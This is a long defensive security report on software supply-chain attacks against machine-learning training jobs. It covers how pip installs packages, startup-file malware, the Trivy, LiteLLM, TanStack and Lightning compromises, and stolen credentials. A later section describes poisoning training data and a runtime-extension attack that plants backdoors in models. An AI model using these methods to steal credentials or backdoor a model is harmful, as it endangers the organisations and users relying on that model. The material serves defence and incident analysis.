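Nguyen and colleagues used Papermill to run 42,546 notebooks from top to bottom, all from more popular GitHub repositories (at least four stars in 2024), and more than 81.5 percent failed. They classed 78.7 percent of the failures as potentially restorable because the notebook lacked only something like an input file or a package. That figure is probably too high, since fixing one error often uncovers another. When they supplied the missing package for the `softmax()` tutorial, the notebook failed on the missing function, and when they supplied the function,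 it failed again two cells later.

These failures are evidence of missing records, not of attacks. They also aren't peculiar to notebooks, since Pimentel and colleagues compare their 24.11 percent with 24.9 percent in an earlier study of software from computer-systems research. The samples consist of public notebooks, many of them coursework or experiments, whereas someone will notice if a notebook in a nightly job fails to run. The studies are more useful as a warning to investigators, because notebooks that nobody has tampered with fail to reproduce their results so often that a mismatch is almost no evidence of tampering.

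Most documented attacks on Jupyter target servers rather than notebook files. In 2022, Aqua Security reported a ransomware attack on a Jupyter server that it had left open as bait. In 2023, Cado Security described Qubitstrike, a campaign that broke into exposed Jupyter servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal cloud credentials. Jupyter servers are designed to let users execute code, so an attacker who can access one without a password can run code without exploiting another flaw. Neither attack depended on changing a notebook that a scheduler would later run.

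### Remedies, and the case for keeping notebooks

Running the notebook itself in production avoids the mistakes that can arise when someone rewrites the researcher's code as a separate program. Papermill's output notebook also keeps the code, parameters and results of each run together, a fuller record than many script-based jobs leave. That record is trustworthy only if the job can't alter it later. BigQuery requires a schedule's service account to have full administrative rights over the bucket that stores the outputs, so malicious code in the notebook could rewrite the records of earlier runs.

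The simplest remedy for hidden state is to restart the kernel and run every cell in order before committing, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend. In the four-cell example, the researcher would then have trained and tested the 9,000-conversation model herself. *FlowBook* (2026) makes this check precise by calling a notebook output-consistent if running all its cells in order, from empty memory, can produce exactly the outputs stored in the file. The definition doesn't compare what is in memory at the end, so the researcher's notebook, which prints nothing, would pass even though her session and a fresh run train different models. A safer rule is to test and release only weights that came from a clean run, which means training the model again. *Plainbook* avoids the problem by always executing cells in order, each starting from the state the previous one produced, but like a clean run, it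 would still execute a malicious cell.

Converting the notebook to a plain script makes changes much easier to read, but this only helps if the scheduler runs the script and not the old notebook. Databricks can save notebooks in what Microsoft's *Manage file assets in Databricks Git folders* calls "source" format, which contains code but no outputs. In the Python version, an install command appears as a comment beginning `# MAGIC`, but Databricks still executes it.

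Teams that keep the notebook format can strip the outputs before each commit with a free tool such as nbstripout. This shortens diffs and keeps customer data out of Git, but it also removes results that teams could compare with later runs. They can preserve those results by storing Papermill's output notebooks in a restricted bucket.

A cell-level diff, such as the one produced by the open-source tool nbdime, matches old cells with new ones and can hide outputs and other clutter, so a new `!pip install` line is easy to spot. Reviewers still need to see the metadata, because Papermill relies on the `parameters` tag. If someone removes the tag, Papermill inserts the schedule's values at the top of the notebook, and the notebook's defaults then overwrite them. A job meant to use a small test dataset could switch to real conversations without any change to its code.

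The strongest remedy for installs inside notebook cells is a fixed container image that already includes every package, run on a network that can't reach PyPI. Removing pip from the image doesn't work for SageMaker Studio's notebook jobs, because their launcher requires it. However, AWS's instructions allow a job to run in a private network without internet access, where an install from PyPI would fail. On 17 November this would have kept the malicious `agent-framework` out of the job, unless someone had built the image during the attack.

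Fixed environments also help with ordinary failures. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) automatically built containers for 443 notebooks from 116 repositories cited in biomedical papers, and reports that the notebooks ran more reliably. However, a researcher who wants a new package has to wait for a new image. A fixed image also doesn't stop malicious code written directly into a cell, because that code needs no package.

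## Unpinned packages and tools

Line 3 of the nightly job runs `pip install -r requirements.txt`. pip, Python's standard installer, can easily install a hundred packages from a file that lists ten. The team chose those ten, but other publishers' dependency lists determine the rest, and what pip installs can change from one night to the next without anyone at the company editing a file.

### How pip chooses what to install

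Suppose the file contains only the line `agent-framework>=1.26.0`. pip requests the list of files that PyPI holds under that name. It drops files for other operating systems or Python versions, anything older than 1.26.0, and normally any pre-releases, then takes the newest version left. That version's metadata lists the packages it needs and the range of versions it accepts for each. pip repeats the search for those packages, then for the packages they need, until nothing is missing. If two packages require incompatible versions of a third, pip tries an older version of one of them. Finally, it unpacks the chosen files into the `site-packages` folder.

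An exact version applies only to the package it names. If the team changed the line to `agent-framework==1.26.0`, pip would still install the newest version of each indirect dependency that the publishers' version ranges allow.

pip leaves an installed package alone if it already satisfies the file, unless someone adds `--upgrade`. If `trainer:latest` had contained version 1.26.0, the nightly job would have kept it on 17 November. The packages in an image are in effect pinned until someone rebuilds the image, and a rebuild can then bring in many new versions at once.

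A pre-release is a version that its publisher has marked as unfinished, such as a beta or a nightly build. pip installs a pre-release only if the requirements file names one or if no finished version fits. The option `--pre` allows pre-releases for every package in the install, so a researcher who uses it to get one experimental feature can end up with unfinished versions of several other packages.

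pip can also search several indexes, the servers that list packages. Companies often keep internal packages on a private index, and PyTorch distributes many GPU builds from its own. The option `--index-url` replaces PyPI with another index, whereas `--extra-index-url` adds one. pip doesn't rank the indexes. It pools their files and takes the highest version that fits, whichever server it comes from. uv, a newer installer, by default stops at the first index that has the package.

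### When package code runs

Most Python packages come as wheels, archives that pip unpacks without running any of the package's code. Others come only as source distributions, which pip builds by running a program that the publisher supplies. That program runs with all the permissions of the job. Pip sometimes has to run it just to find out what the package depends on, so even `pip download`, which installs nothing, can execute the publisher's code.

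To build a package from source, pip creates a temporary environment and installs the build tools the package requests, usually in their newest versions. The exact versions in `requirements.txt` don't apply there. A team can tell pip to refuse source distributions, but then has to build its own wheels for packages that don't offer them, including some GPU extensions.

Code in a wheel runs after installation, often when a program imports the package. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the Python package for the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM said its users were safe because the malware ran on import, and LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service without importing the package.

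Some malware can run without its package being imported. Whenever Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in `site-packages`, which mainly list extra folders to search but can also contain code. The agent-framework attackers used such a file. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the release contained both a `.pth` file and a `sitecustomize.py`, another file that Python runs at startup. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, Python's developers have discussed the risk but kept the feature because legitimate software relies on it. Recent versions of Python skip hidden `.pth` files.

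| Moment | What triggers the code | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Building from source | pip builds the package or reads its dependencies | None of the attacks in this section |
| Import | A program imports the package or the altered part of it | `torchtriton` (2022), LiteLLM 1.82.7, `mistralai` 2.4.6, Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 |
| Python start | Any Python program starts in that environment | LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |

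A startup file runs in every Python process that a training job starts. The notebook's kernel is one such process, and a large job may add one for each GPU and several more to load data. The next pip command will also run the file, because pip is a Python program. Import-triggered malware, by contrast, runs only if something imports the package that contains it.

This also explains why accounts of the March attack on LiteLLM differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* says the malware ran on install, while others say it ran on import or at startup. Unpacking the wheel didn't run any code, but the malware in version 1.82.8 ran the next time Python started, which in an automated job is usually within seconds.

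Installing a package in a sandbox and importing it may not reveal malware. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports a campaign that the security company Island had traced back to September. One of the campaign's packages, `mailreader`, works as a mail parser. Its malicious content is in a disguised settings file, and the code that loads this file is in a second package from a different account. The content stays encrypted unless the program has already loaded part of `requests`, a common Python library. A scanner that imports `mailreader` by itself therefore detects nothing wrong, but a real application may well trigger the malware. The malware then installs a `.pth` file that keeps running after someone uninstalls the package.

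### Code that arrives with tools and models

Other pipeline commands install software similarly. On many Linux systems, `apt-get install` followed by a program's name installs the newest version the configured servers offer. A workflow that names a GitHub action by its tag runs whatever commit the tag points to when the workflow runs.

Some models also come with their own code. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library can load a model whose design it doesn't already support. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads Python files from the model's repository and executes them. The `revision` setting accepts a branch, a tag or a commit hash. If it isn't set, the library uses the newest commit on `main`, so anyone who can push to that repository can run code in the training job. A model's configuration can also refer to code in another repository, which has a separate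 setting, `code_revision`, so pinning only the model's revision doesn't stop the code from changing.

The weights file can be dangerous too. Older formats use pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, which can run code when a program loads the file. Since version 2.6 (January 2025), PyTorch has by default refused pickle files that contain more than tensors and a few other simple types. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024) reports 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset-loading scripts in a scan of more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. The share is very small, but the count includes only what the scanner could recognise.

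The nightly job reads its starting model from the company's bucket, so a stranger's new commit can't reach it overnight. But someone copied the model into that bucket, and if the folder includes Python files and the notebook allows remote code, the job executes those files every night.

### Four routes to a malicious package

An attacker can take over a package that the team already uses, or publish a new one under a similar name, a name that the team expects from another index, or a name that a coding model has made up.

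**A hijacked real package** can reach a team that makes no mistake beyond accepting new versions. PyPI notes that most malware there arrives as new projects, and that it receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, including harmless ones. Hijackers instead add malicious code to packages already in wide use. They get in through insecure release workflows or with tokens stolen from developers who installed an earlier malicious version, so each successful attack can supply the tokens for the next.

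**Lookalike packages** rely on people mistyping or misreading a package name. In January 2025, while the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was in the news, someone uploaded packages to PyPI called `deepseeek` and `deepseekai` that stole environment variables. Positive Technologies, the security company that found them, counted 222 downloads before PyPI removed them. Lookalikes usually get few downloads because few people make the same mistake in a short time.

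**Dependency confusion** exploits the way pip pools packages from several indexes. At the end of 2022, PyTorch published its nightly builds and their dependency `torchtriton` on its own index. An outsider registered the unclaimed name `torchtriton` on PyPI and uploaded malicious code under it. PyTorch warned that anyone who had installed the Linux nightly builds with pip between 25 and 30 December might have received the outsider's package. Stable releases were unaffected.

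PyTorch said that PyPI takes precedence over other indexes. pip generally installs the higher version, which helps the attacker just as much because anyone can choose a high version number. The malicious code ran only when a program imported `triton`, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so many of the machines that installed the package probably never ran the code. PyTorch renamed its dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI. A company with internal packages can do the same, or make its jobs install everything from a single index it controls.

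**Coding models sometimes invent plausible package names**, which an attacker can then register. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) analyzed 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples generated by 16 language models. Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7 percent didn't exist, with an average of 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43 percent of the names came back in all ten repetitions, so an attacker could have predicted them. These models are now old, and a current coding agent can check whether a package exists before installing it, but that check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name.

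Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tested whether people would install such a package. The command `pip install huggingface-cli` kept appearing in models' answers, although the real tool belongs to a package with a different name. He uploaded an empty package under the invented name and reported in 2024 that it had received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the command into the instructions for one of its research projects.

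Pinning exact versions helps against hijacks and, if the team also checks hashes, against dependency confusion. It does not help a team that pins a lookalike or an invented package, because the name is wrong.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM in March 2026

Trivy is an open-source scanner that many teams run in CI to check container images and files for known security flaws. Attackers first broke into its repository in late February 2026 through a `pull_request_target` workflow, the kind of trigger that had exposed Ultralytics. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. Aqua Security suggests in its advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets as they were issued.

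On 19 March a group calling itself TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, the GitHub action that runs Trivy, to malicious commits. It did the same to all seven tags of `setup-trivy`, which installs the scanner, and released a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. The altered `trivy-action` ran a credential stealer before the real scan. Trend Micro notes that the scan produced its normal output, so users saw no sign of trouble.

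The only `trivy-action` tag left intact, 0.35.0, belonged to an immutable release. Aqua Security had turned on immutable releases two weeks earlier. Teams that had pinned the action to a full commit hash were mostly safe too. But versions from before April 2025 fetched `setup-trivy` by tag, so teams that had pinned one of those older commits got a clean `trivy-action` that then downloaded a malicious `setup-trivy`.

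LiteLLM ran its scan on CircleCI. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the job's environment held more than 230 secrets, including the password for publishing on PyPI. An advisory reposted by Openwall (2026) attributes the two malicious LiteLLM releases to a token exposed through the compromised Trivy. The attackers uploaded both straight to PyPI, and LiteLLM later confirmed that no malicious code had reached its main branch.

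| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March, about 17:43 | The attackers start rewriting the tags of both Trivy actions |
| 19 March, 18:22 | Trivy 0.69.4 becomes available |
| 19 March, about 21:42 | The exposure window of Trivy 0.69.4 ends |
| 20 March, about 05:40 | The exposure window of `trivy-action` ends |
| 24 March, 10:39 | The attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
| 24 March, 10:52 | The attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
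| 24 March, 11:48 | A user reports the malware on LiteLLM's GitHub page |
| 24 March, 12:49 | The attackers close that report, using the account of LiteLLM's chief executive |
| 24 March, about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package, by PyPI's own figures |
| 24 March, by 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI finish deleting both versions |

Version 1.82.7 hid its code in LiteLLM's proxy module, so a program that never imported this module was safe. Thirteen minutes later, 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started, even if the program never imported the module. This file also led to the malware's discovery. It launched another Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how this froze the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch.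 He was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor, and the plugin installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency.

The attackers also tried to hide the public warning under spam comments. Boost Security counted 334 comments on the GitHub report and classed 293 as noise, which repeated eight stock phrases such as "Thanks for the tip!". Many came from accounts that had belonged to real developers for years, which suggests that TeamPCP was using stolen logins. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of the group, according to Martin.

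#### Action or system package

LiteLLM ran its Trivy scan on CircleCI, in a job that installed Trivy as a Linux system package with `apt-get install` and didn't name a version. Boost Security found no use of `trivy-action` in LiteLLM's GitHub workflows. The rewritten tags therefore can't have been the direct route for the attack, although Snyk traces it to them and Trend Micro blames the compromise of Trivy in GitHub Actions.

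It is less certain that this command fetched the malicious release, version 0.69.4. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) state in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* that it did. They show the install command and LiteLLM's later correction, but no log of a run that received that version. Boost Security checked logs from a sample of runs between 19 and 24 March, and in all of them the command had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. Boost Security thinks it more likely that a CI job or a developer's computer downloaded the malicious program from Trivy's GitHub releases or as a container image.

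The sampled logs don't rule out that a compromised Trivy came through `apt-get`. Aqua Security's advisory lists Linux packages among the poisoned files, which were available for about three hours on the evening of 19 March, and a single unsampled run in that period would have been enough to install one. Dholakia and Jaff also believe that a compromised Trivy package ran during the scan. The most likely route is therefore LiteLLM's use of Trivy as an unpinned system package, but none of these accounts includes the log entry that would prove it.

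LiteLLM corrected the script by pinning Trivy to version 0.69.3. The new command doesn't check a hash, so by itself it would accept any file with that version number. The risk is lower here because 0.69.3 is an immutable release.

### How long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available

LiteLLM said the exposure window lasted about 40 minutes from 10:39, while PyPI reported 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. Neither account explains the difference, but the other evidence supports PyPI's figure.

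If the package was available for only 40 minutes from 10:39, PyPI would have quarantined it at about 11:19, before anyone reported it. The public report on GitHub came at 11:48, and PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads, which over 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM combined. PyPI also runs the servers and carried out the quarantine.

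Other accounts give still longer windows. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* cites NHS England for a quarantine at 13:38. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites a window of more than six hours from Google's investigation of its agent toolkit, ADK. LiteLLM itself told users to check installs up to 16:00. A longer window makes sense for a team deciding which machines to investigate, since a company's cache can keep supplying a file after PyPI has withdrawn it. PyPI's figure is better for calculating how fast the malware spread.

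### How many installs were unpinned

PyPI estimates that between 40 and 50 percent of LiteLLM installs take the newest version automatically. It based this on the 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 783 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or 1,488 to 1,984 a minute, so the unrounded range is 39 to 53 percent.

The estimate assumes that downloads arrive evenly through the week. The attack fell on a Tuesday, from late morning to early afternoon in western Europe, when automated builds there were probably busier than at night or on weekends. If normal traffic in those hours was higher than the weekly average, the unpinned share was lower than estimated. The share also depends on the weekly download total, and Trend Micro's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day for LiteLLM would reduce it to 33 percent.

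The estimate also treats every download of a malicious version as a separate unpinned install, which makes it too high. Security scanners and mirrors automatically download new releases without installing them. Some teams that pin their packages use a bot that proposes each new version in a pull request, and their CI then installs it for testing. One machine could also have downloaded both malicious versions and been counted twice.

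One error instead inflates the count of pinned installs. A team that accepts any LiteLLM version below 1.80 has not pinned the package, but its installs would have avoided the malware and been counted as pinned.

Between a third and a half of LiteLLM downloads appear to have taken the newest version within minutes of its release. These are shares of downloads, not of companies or projects, so a build system that reinstalls its packages 500 times a day counts as much as 500 people who each install LiteLLM once.

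As a rough comparison, the October attack's rate of about 475 downloads a minute would be 24 to 32 percent of LiteLLM's normal rate in March. That could mean that more teams had pinned LiteLLM by October, but confirming it would require LiteLLM's weekly downloads for that month.

### Lightning and Agent Framework

The same problem affected Lightning, a framework that manages the training loop for PyTorch models. On 30 April 2026, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 with a credential stealer that ran on import. Training scripts normally import their framework at the start, so the stealer would have run before training began. The package gets more than 11 million downloads a month, according to Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*.

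Costa found strong signs that the attackers had bypassed the project's release system. GitHub had no matching releases, and the attackers' upload tool ran on Python 3.14, while the project's ran on 3.9. The normal process also publishes three related packages within seconds, but this time only `lightning` appeared. The attackers probably had a valid publishing token, but Costa could not tell whether they had stolen only the token or had taken over a maintainer's account or a whole computer.

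It is unclear how long the malicious versions were available. Costa reports only that PyPI quarantined them "within hours", and the maintainers' advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), gives no times. The two sources also differ on which package was affected. The OSV entry lists `pytorch-lightning`, a related package, whereas Costa found malicious versions only of `lightning`. Teams checking old installs should search for both names, since a tool that relies only on the OSV entry could miss `lightning`.

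The compromise of Microsoft's Agent Framework package shows that a large company's name on a package is little protection. `agent-framework` is a meta-package, which exists mainly to install other packages, and the attackers needed only to add startup files to it. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) names eight security companies that had published reports by the next day. Many companies now watch new releases of popular packages, which helps explain why the exposure window was under an hour.

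### How projects declare their dependencies

Few studies measure how companies' training pipelines declare dependencies, because the files are private. Studies of public code suggest that loose version ranges are normal. *PyPitfall* examined 378,573 packages on PyPI and found that 141,044 of them, or 37 percent, accept at least one dependency version with a known security flaw. That figure covers all kinds of software and is only an indirect measure of pinning, since a package can accept a wide range of versions with no known flaws.

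After the March attack, FutureSearch counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88 percent had version rules that would have accepted the malicious releases. These figures are more relevant to machine learning because LiteLLM's dependents are mostly AI tools. Several of the best-known projects among them, including the experiment tracker MLflow and the agent framework CrewAI, proposed changes on the day of the attack to exclude the malicious versions.

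Libraries have good reason to publish version ranges, so the 88 percent doesn't mean that all those developers were careless. A library has to share an environment with other libraries, and if each one required a different exact version of LiteLLM, pip could not install them together. Nothing else has to install a training job, so its owners can name one exact version of every package, direct and indirect, without causing conflicts for anyone else.

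Many research projects record even less. Most of the notebooks that Pimentel and colleagues tried to run had no standard dependency file, although habits may have improved since 2018.

The build for LiteLLM's official container image pinned exact package versions, and LiteLLM reported that the March attack did not affect customers who ran the image. However, the company's security scan did not pin a version of Trivy, and the stolen publishing token most likely came from that scan.

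## What malicious code can reach inside a training job

LiteLLM probably lost its publishing token through a scan that only had to look for security flaws but ran in a job with more than 230 secrets. Training jobs can also hold secrets that training doesn't need.

### Where the nightly job is exposed

The malware that TeamPCP spread in March 2026, first through the Trivy scanner and then through LiteLLM, illustrates what thieves look for. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the code in LiteLLM copied SSH keys, which let a user log in to other machines, and cloud logins saved in configuration files. It also searched the memory of running programs, where it could find secrets that GitHub hides in a job's logs.

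On rented machines, the malware queried the cloud metadata service, which the provider runs at an address reachable only from the machine itself. If an administrator has given the machine a role (a named set of permissions), any program on it can normally get temporary credentials from this service. The nightly job's GPU machine may have such a role even though nobody on the team ever stored a key for it. If so, malicious code could still reach the buckets through the role after the cloud key was deleted from the environment variables.

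Many companies train models on Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers across a group of machines. The LiteLLM malware tried to read the whole group's secrets and start its own containers on every machine. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) confirms that the code could attempt this, but notes that public reports don't establish that it succeeded wherever it ran.

| Place | What the nightly job has there | What malicious code could do |
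|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The cloning token and the cloud key | Copy both |
| Configuration files | Any logins left in the image or on the disk | Copy them |
| Metadata service | Temporary credentials for the machine's role | Request them |
| Data bucket | The starting model and customer conversations | Copy them, or alter them on the way into training |
| Checkpoints (weights saved during training) and the weights bucket | The new model | Copy, alter or replace it |
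| Experiment tracker, if the team uses one | Settings, scores and often models from earlier runs | Read other projects or falsify scores |
| Network | The internet and the company's internal systems | Send data out or attack other machines |

### Stolen credentials

Credentials are short, so malware can send them out in a moment, and a thief can use them long after the job has ended. The largest body of evidence comes from CloudSEK, a security company that obtained files the attackers had collected in March. In August 2026 it published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations, based on about 434,000 files. The Hacker News (2026) names Nvidia, Cisco and Siemens among the entries.

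Neither number is a count of victims. CloudSEK matched files to organisations using clues such as machine names and the email domains of people who had committed code. It told The Hacker News that one file corresponds roughly to one job run, and that it does not present the total as a count of separate jobs. But in its own timeline, CloudSEK describes the 434,000 files as potentially exposed pipelines, which overstates the number of pipelines because one pipeline can run hundreds of times. CloudSEK would not say whether any organisation disputed being on the list.

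Most of the exposure on the list probably came from Trivy, although headlines tied it to LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 of the organisations, or 95 percent, first appeared before 24 March, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. The remaining 5 percent doesn't measure LiteLLM's share, because an organisation exposed through Trivy on 19 March could have installed LiteLLM five days later. The matching also relies on details found in CI jobs, so it probably misses many laptops and servers.

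SOCRadar counted how many organisations had each type of credential in their files:

| Credential | Organisations | What it can open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed session tokens (JWTs) | 1,001 | Internal services, often only for a short time |
| Private keys | 481 | Servers, encrypted connections or software signing |
| Amazon cloud keys | 321 | Cloud accounts, including storage |
| GitLab tokens | 309 | Source code and pipelines |
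| GitHub tokens (classic) | 184 | Source code and pipelines |
| OpenAI API keys | 157 | Paid use of models |
| Docker tokens | 55 | Container images |

Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, gives nearly the same counts by type. The total in his title is harder to defend, because CloudSEK warns that the 8,844 secrets it lists for a sample of 35 organisations are not confirmed thefts and may include duplicates, and SOCRadar found one entry with 3,459 secrets in six files. The attackers did have the files, so it is sensible to treat any secret in them as stolen, although it is unknown how many still worked.

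A few organisations have confirmed damage. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy compromise let attackers into a European Commission account at Amazon's cloud service. The attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the account's key was stolen on 19 March, the first alerts came on 24 March and the key was revoked the next day, so it worked for about six days. Checkmarx, a security company, said that credentials stolen through Trivy gave intruders access to its GitHub repositories. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with expert-made training data, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it.

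Australian police say TeamPCP compromised more than a thousand organisations and stole the credentials of more than half a million users, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). Those figures cover all the group's attacks. The FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original attack.

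### Stolen access used to publish more malware

Some credentials let a thief publish software under someone else's name. CloudSEK reports that LiteLLM's CI exposed publishing credentials for PyPI and two container registries, though only the PyPI credential is known to have been misused. Attackers used stolen Docker Hub credentials to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy on 22 March, three days after the main attack.

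A worm automates this step. On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP attacked TanStack, a set of free tools for building web interfaces, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the campaign compromised more than 170 npm and PyPI packages that day.

The malicious `mistralai` release came from the same worm. OSV's *Malicious code in mistralai (PyPI)* (2026) describes it as stealing credentials and then spreading to every package it could access. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the incident to one developer's device. GitLab lists no matching commit, tag or release run in the project's repository, so the upload bypassed Mistral's normal release process. The release stayed on PyPI for about three hours. Mistral's compromised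 npm packages did no harm because they called a file that didn't exist.

The nightly job holds no publishing token, so malware in it could not upload packages in the company's name. It could still spread if the token used to clone the repository also grants write access, which is easy to overlook. The malware could then push a commit to `nightly` and run again the next evening, even after the team had removed the bad package.

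### Copied code, data and weights

The TanStack attack also led to thefts of source code, and four companies have described what they lost. The malware got in through developers' computers or CI machines, and none of the four reported a breach of a training job.

OpenAI disclosed on 13 May that the attack had affected two employees' devices. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that attackers took "limited credential material" from internal code repositories those employees could open, and says they took no other information or code. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. The affected repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution and required Mac users to update, but did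 not say whether the attackers had copied them. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, points out that such a statement covers only the supplier's own systems, so customers still have to check theirs.

Mistral's advisory reports no impact on its infrastructure and doesn't mention leaked code. In a separate statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the company confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code-management system. It said the data involved was not part of its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. TeamPCP claimed to have 450 repositories, about 5 GB, with code for training, fine-tuning and running models, and asked $25,000 for them. In its statement, Mistral neither confirmed nor ruled out that some training code was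 among the files.

On 17 September someone again advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied any intrusion. Amir (2026) noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the advertised code looked much like the material from May. Both the advertisement and the denial would be consistent with someone reselling that material.

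According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026), an attacker copied about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company, on 22 May. The attacker used the GitHub token of an employee who had just left, but whose access CrowdSec had kept open so that he could finish some work. CrowdSec learned of the theft only when its code appeared on a forum in September. The copied files included data science scripts and models, the rules for deciding which internet addresses to block, and the email addresses of 83 users. CrowdSec denies that anyone changed its code or accessed its infrastructure and databases. It believes TanStack malware had infected the former employee's laptop and says GitHub's support staff confirmed this, but it has not published GitHub's findings or identified the package that carried the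 malware.

Attackers copied all the repositories of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, although most of its code was already public. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) also reports that the copies included business contacts' names and email addresses. Copied code can contain credentials too. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of private repositories.

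None of these companies reported the theft of a large production model. CrowdSec's models come closest, but the company hasn't said what they were. A model's size does little to prevent theft. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB, far less than the attackers took from the Commission's account. With the nightly job's cloud key, a thief could download the starting model and the conversations directly from the data bucket, bypassing the training machine. The key cannot read the weights bucket, but malware in the job could copy the new weights from memory.

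### Tampering with the trained model

Malicious code can also change what the job produces. It could alter the training data after the notebook has loaded it, for example by adding conversations in which the chatbot answers a certain phrase with a link to a fake login page. A model trained to behave normally until such a trigger appears has a backdoor. The code could also change the training program, perhaps by dropping the examples that teach the chatbot to refuse certain requests. The simplest attack would be to let training finish and then save a different model in the weights bucket.

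A **runtime extension** works at a lower level. Runtimes, the programs that run models, accept add-ons to support many kinds of chips, and some add-ons can read and change the numbers inside a model during training. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used runtime. At each training step, the software computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight, and then adjusts the weights. The extension acts between these two operations.

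In the main test by Rahaman and colleagues, an outside partner added a poisoned image with a visible trigger and a faint hidden signal to the training data. Whenever a malicious extension detected the signal, it strengthened the image's effect on the weights and fed the same effect back into later training steps. With a single poisoned image, the backdoor worked more than 97 percent of the time on three standard image datasets. The researchers say ordinary attacks need 5 to 10 percent of the training data to be poisoned, whereas real attackers usually control less than 0.1 percent of public data.

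The extension could also hide the training settings, such as the learning rate, in the finished weights. A partner who knew the code could recover them without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset tested. None of five malware scanners flagged the extension.

These results come from a research attack designed for a specific target. The backdoor tests used image classifiers, and the victim had to install the extension and train on the partner's image. PyTorch exposes less of the training process to add-ons than ONNX Runtime does, but code running in the same process can reach similar data through PyTorch's documented functions. The experiments are good evidence that checking the data and the finished model can miss an attack on the training software. They provide little evidence about how often attackers would use this method, because an intruder who can write to the weights bucket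 has easier options.

The closest case outside research is ByteDance's allegation that an intern sabotaged its training code in 2024. CloudSEK, SOCRadar and the affected companies describe no altered model in their accounts of the Trivy, LiteLLM and TanStack attacks. This is weak reassurance, because the malware in those attacks was built to steal. A company could also easily miss a small change to a model, since two untampered training runs produce different weights.

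### Limits on what the code can use

The first measure is to give each job a role with only the permissions it needs. The nightly job could be allowed to read the starting model and the latest conversations, but not older ones. It could be allowed to add new files to the weights bucket, but not to replace or delete earlier models. Its cloning token could be read-only and restricted to one repository. If three years of messages are stored and the job trains on one day's, someone who steals its key can then read only that day's messages.

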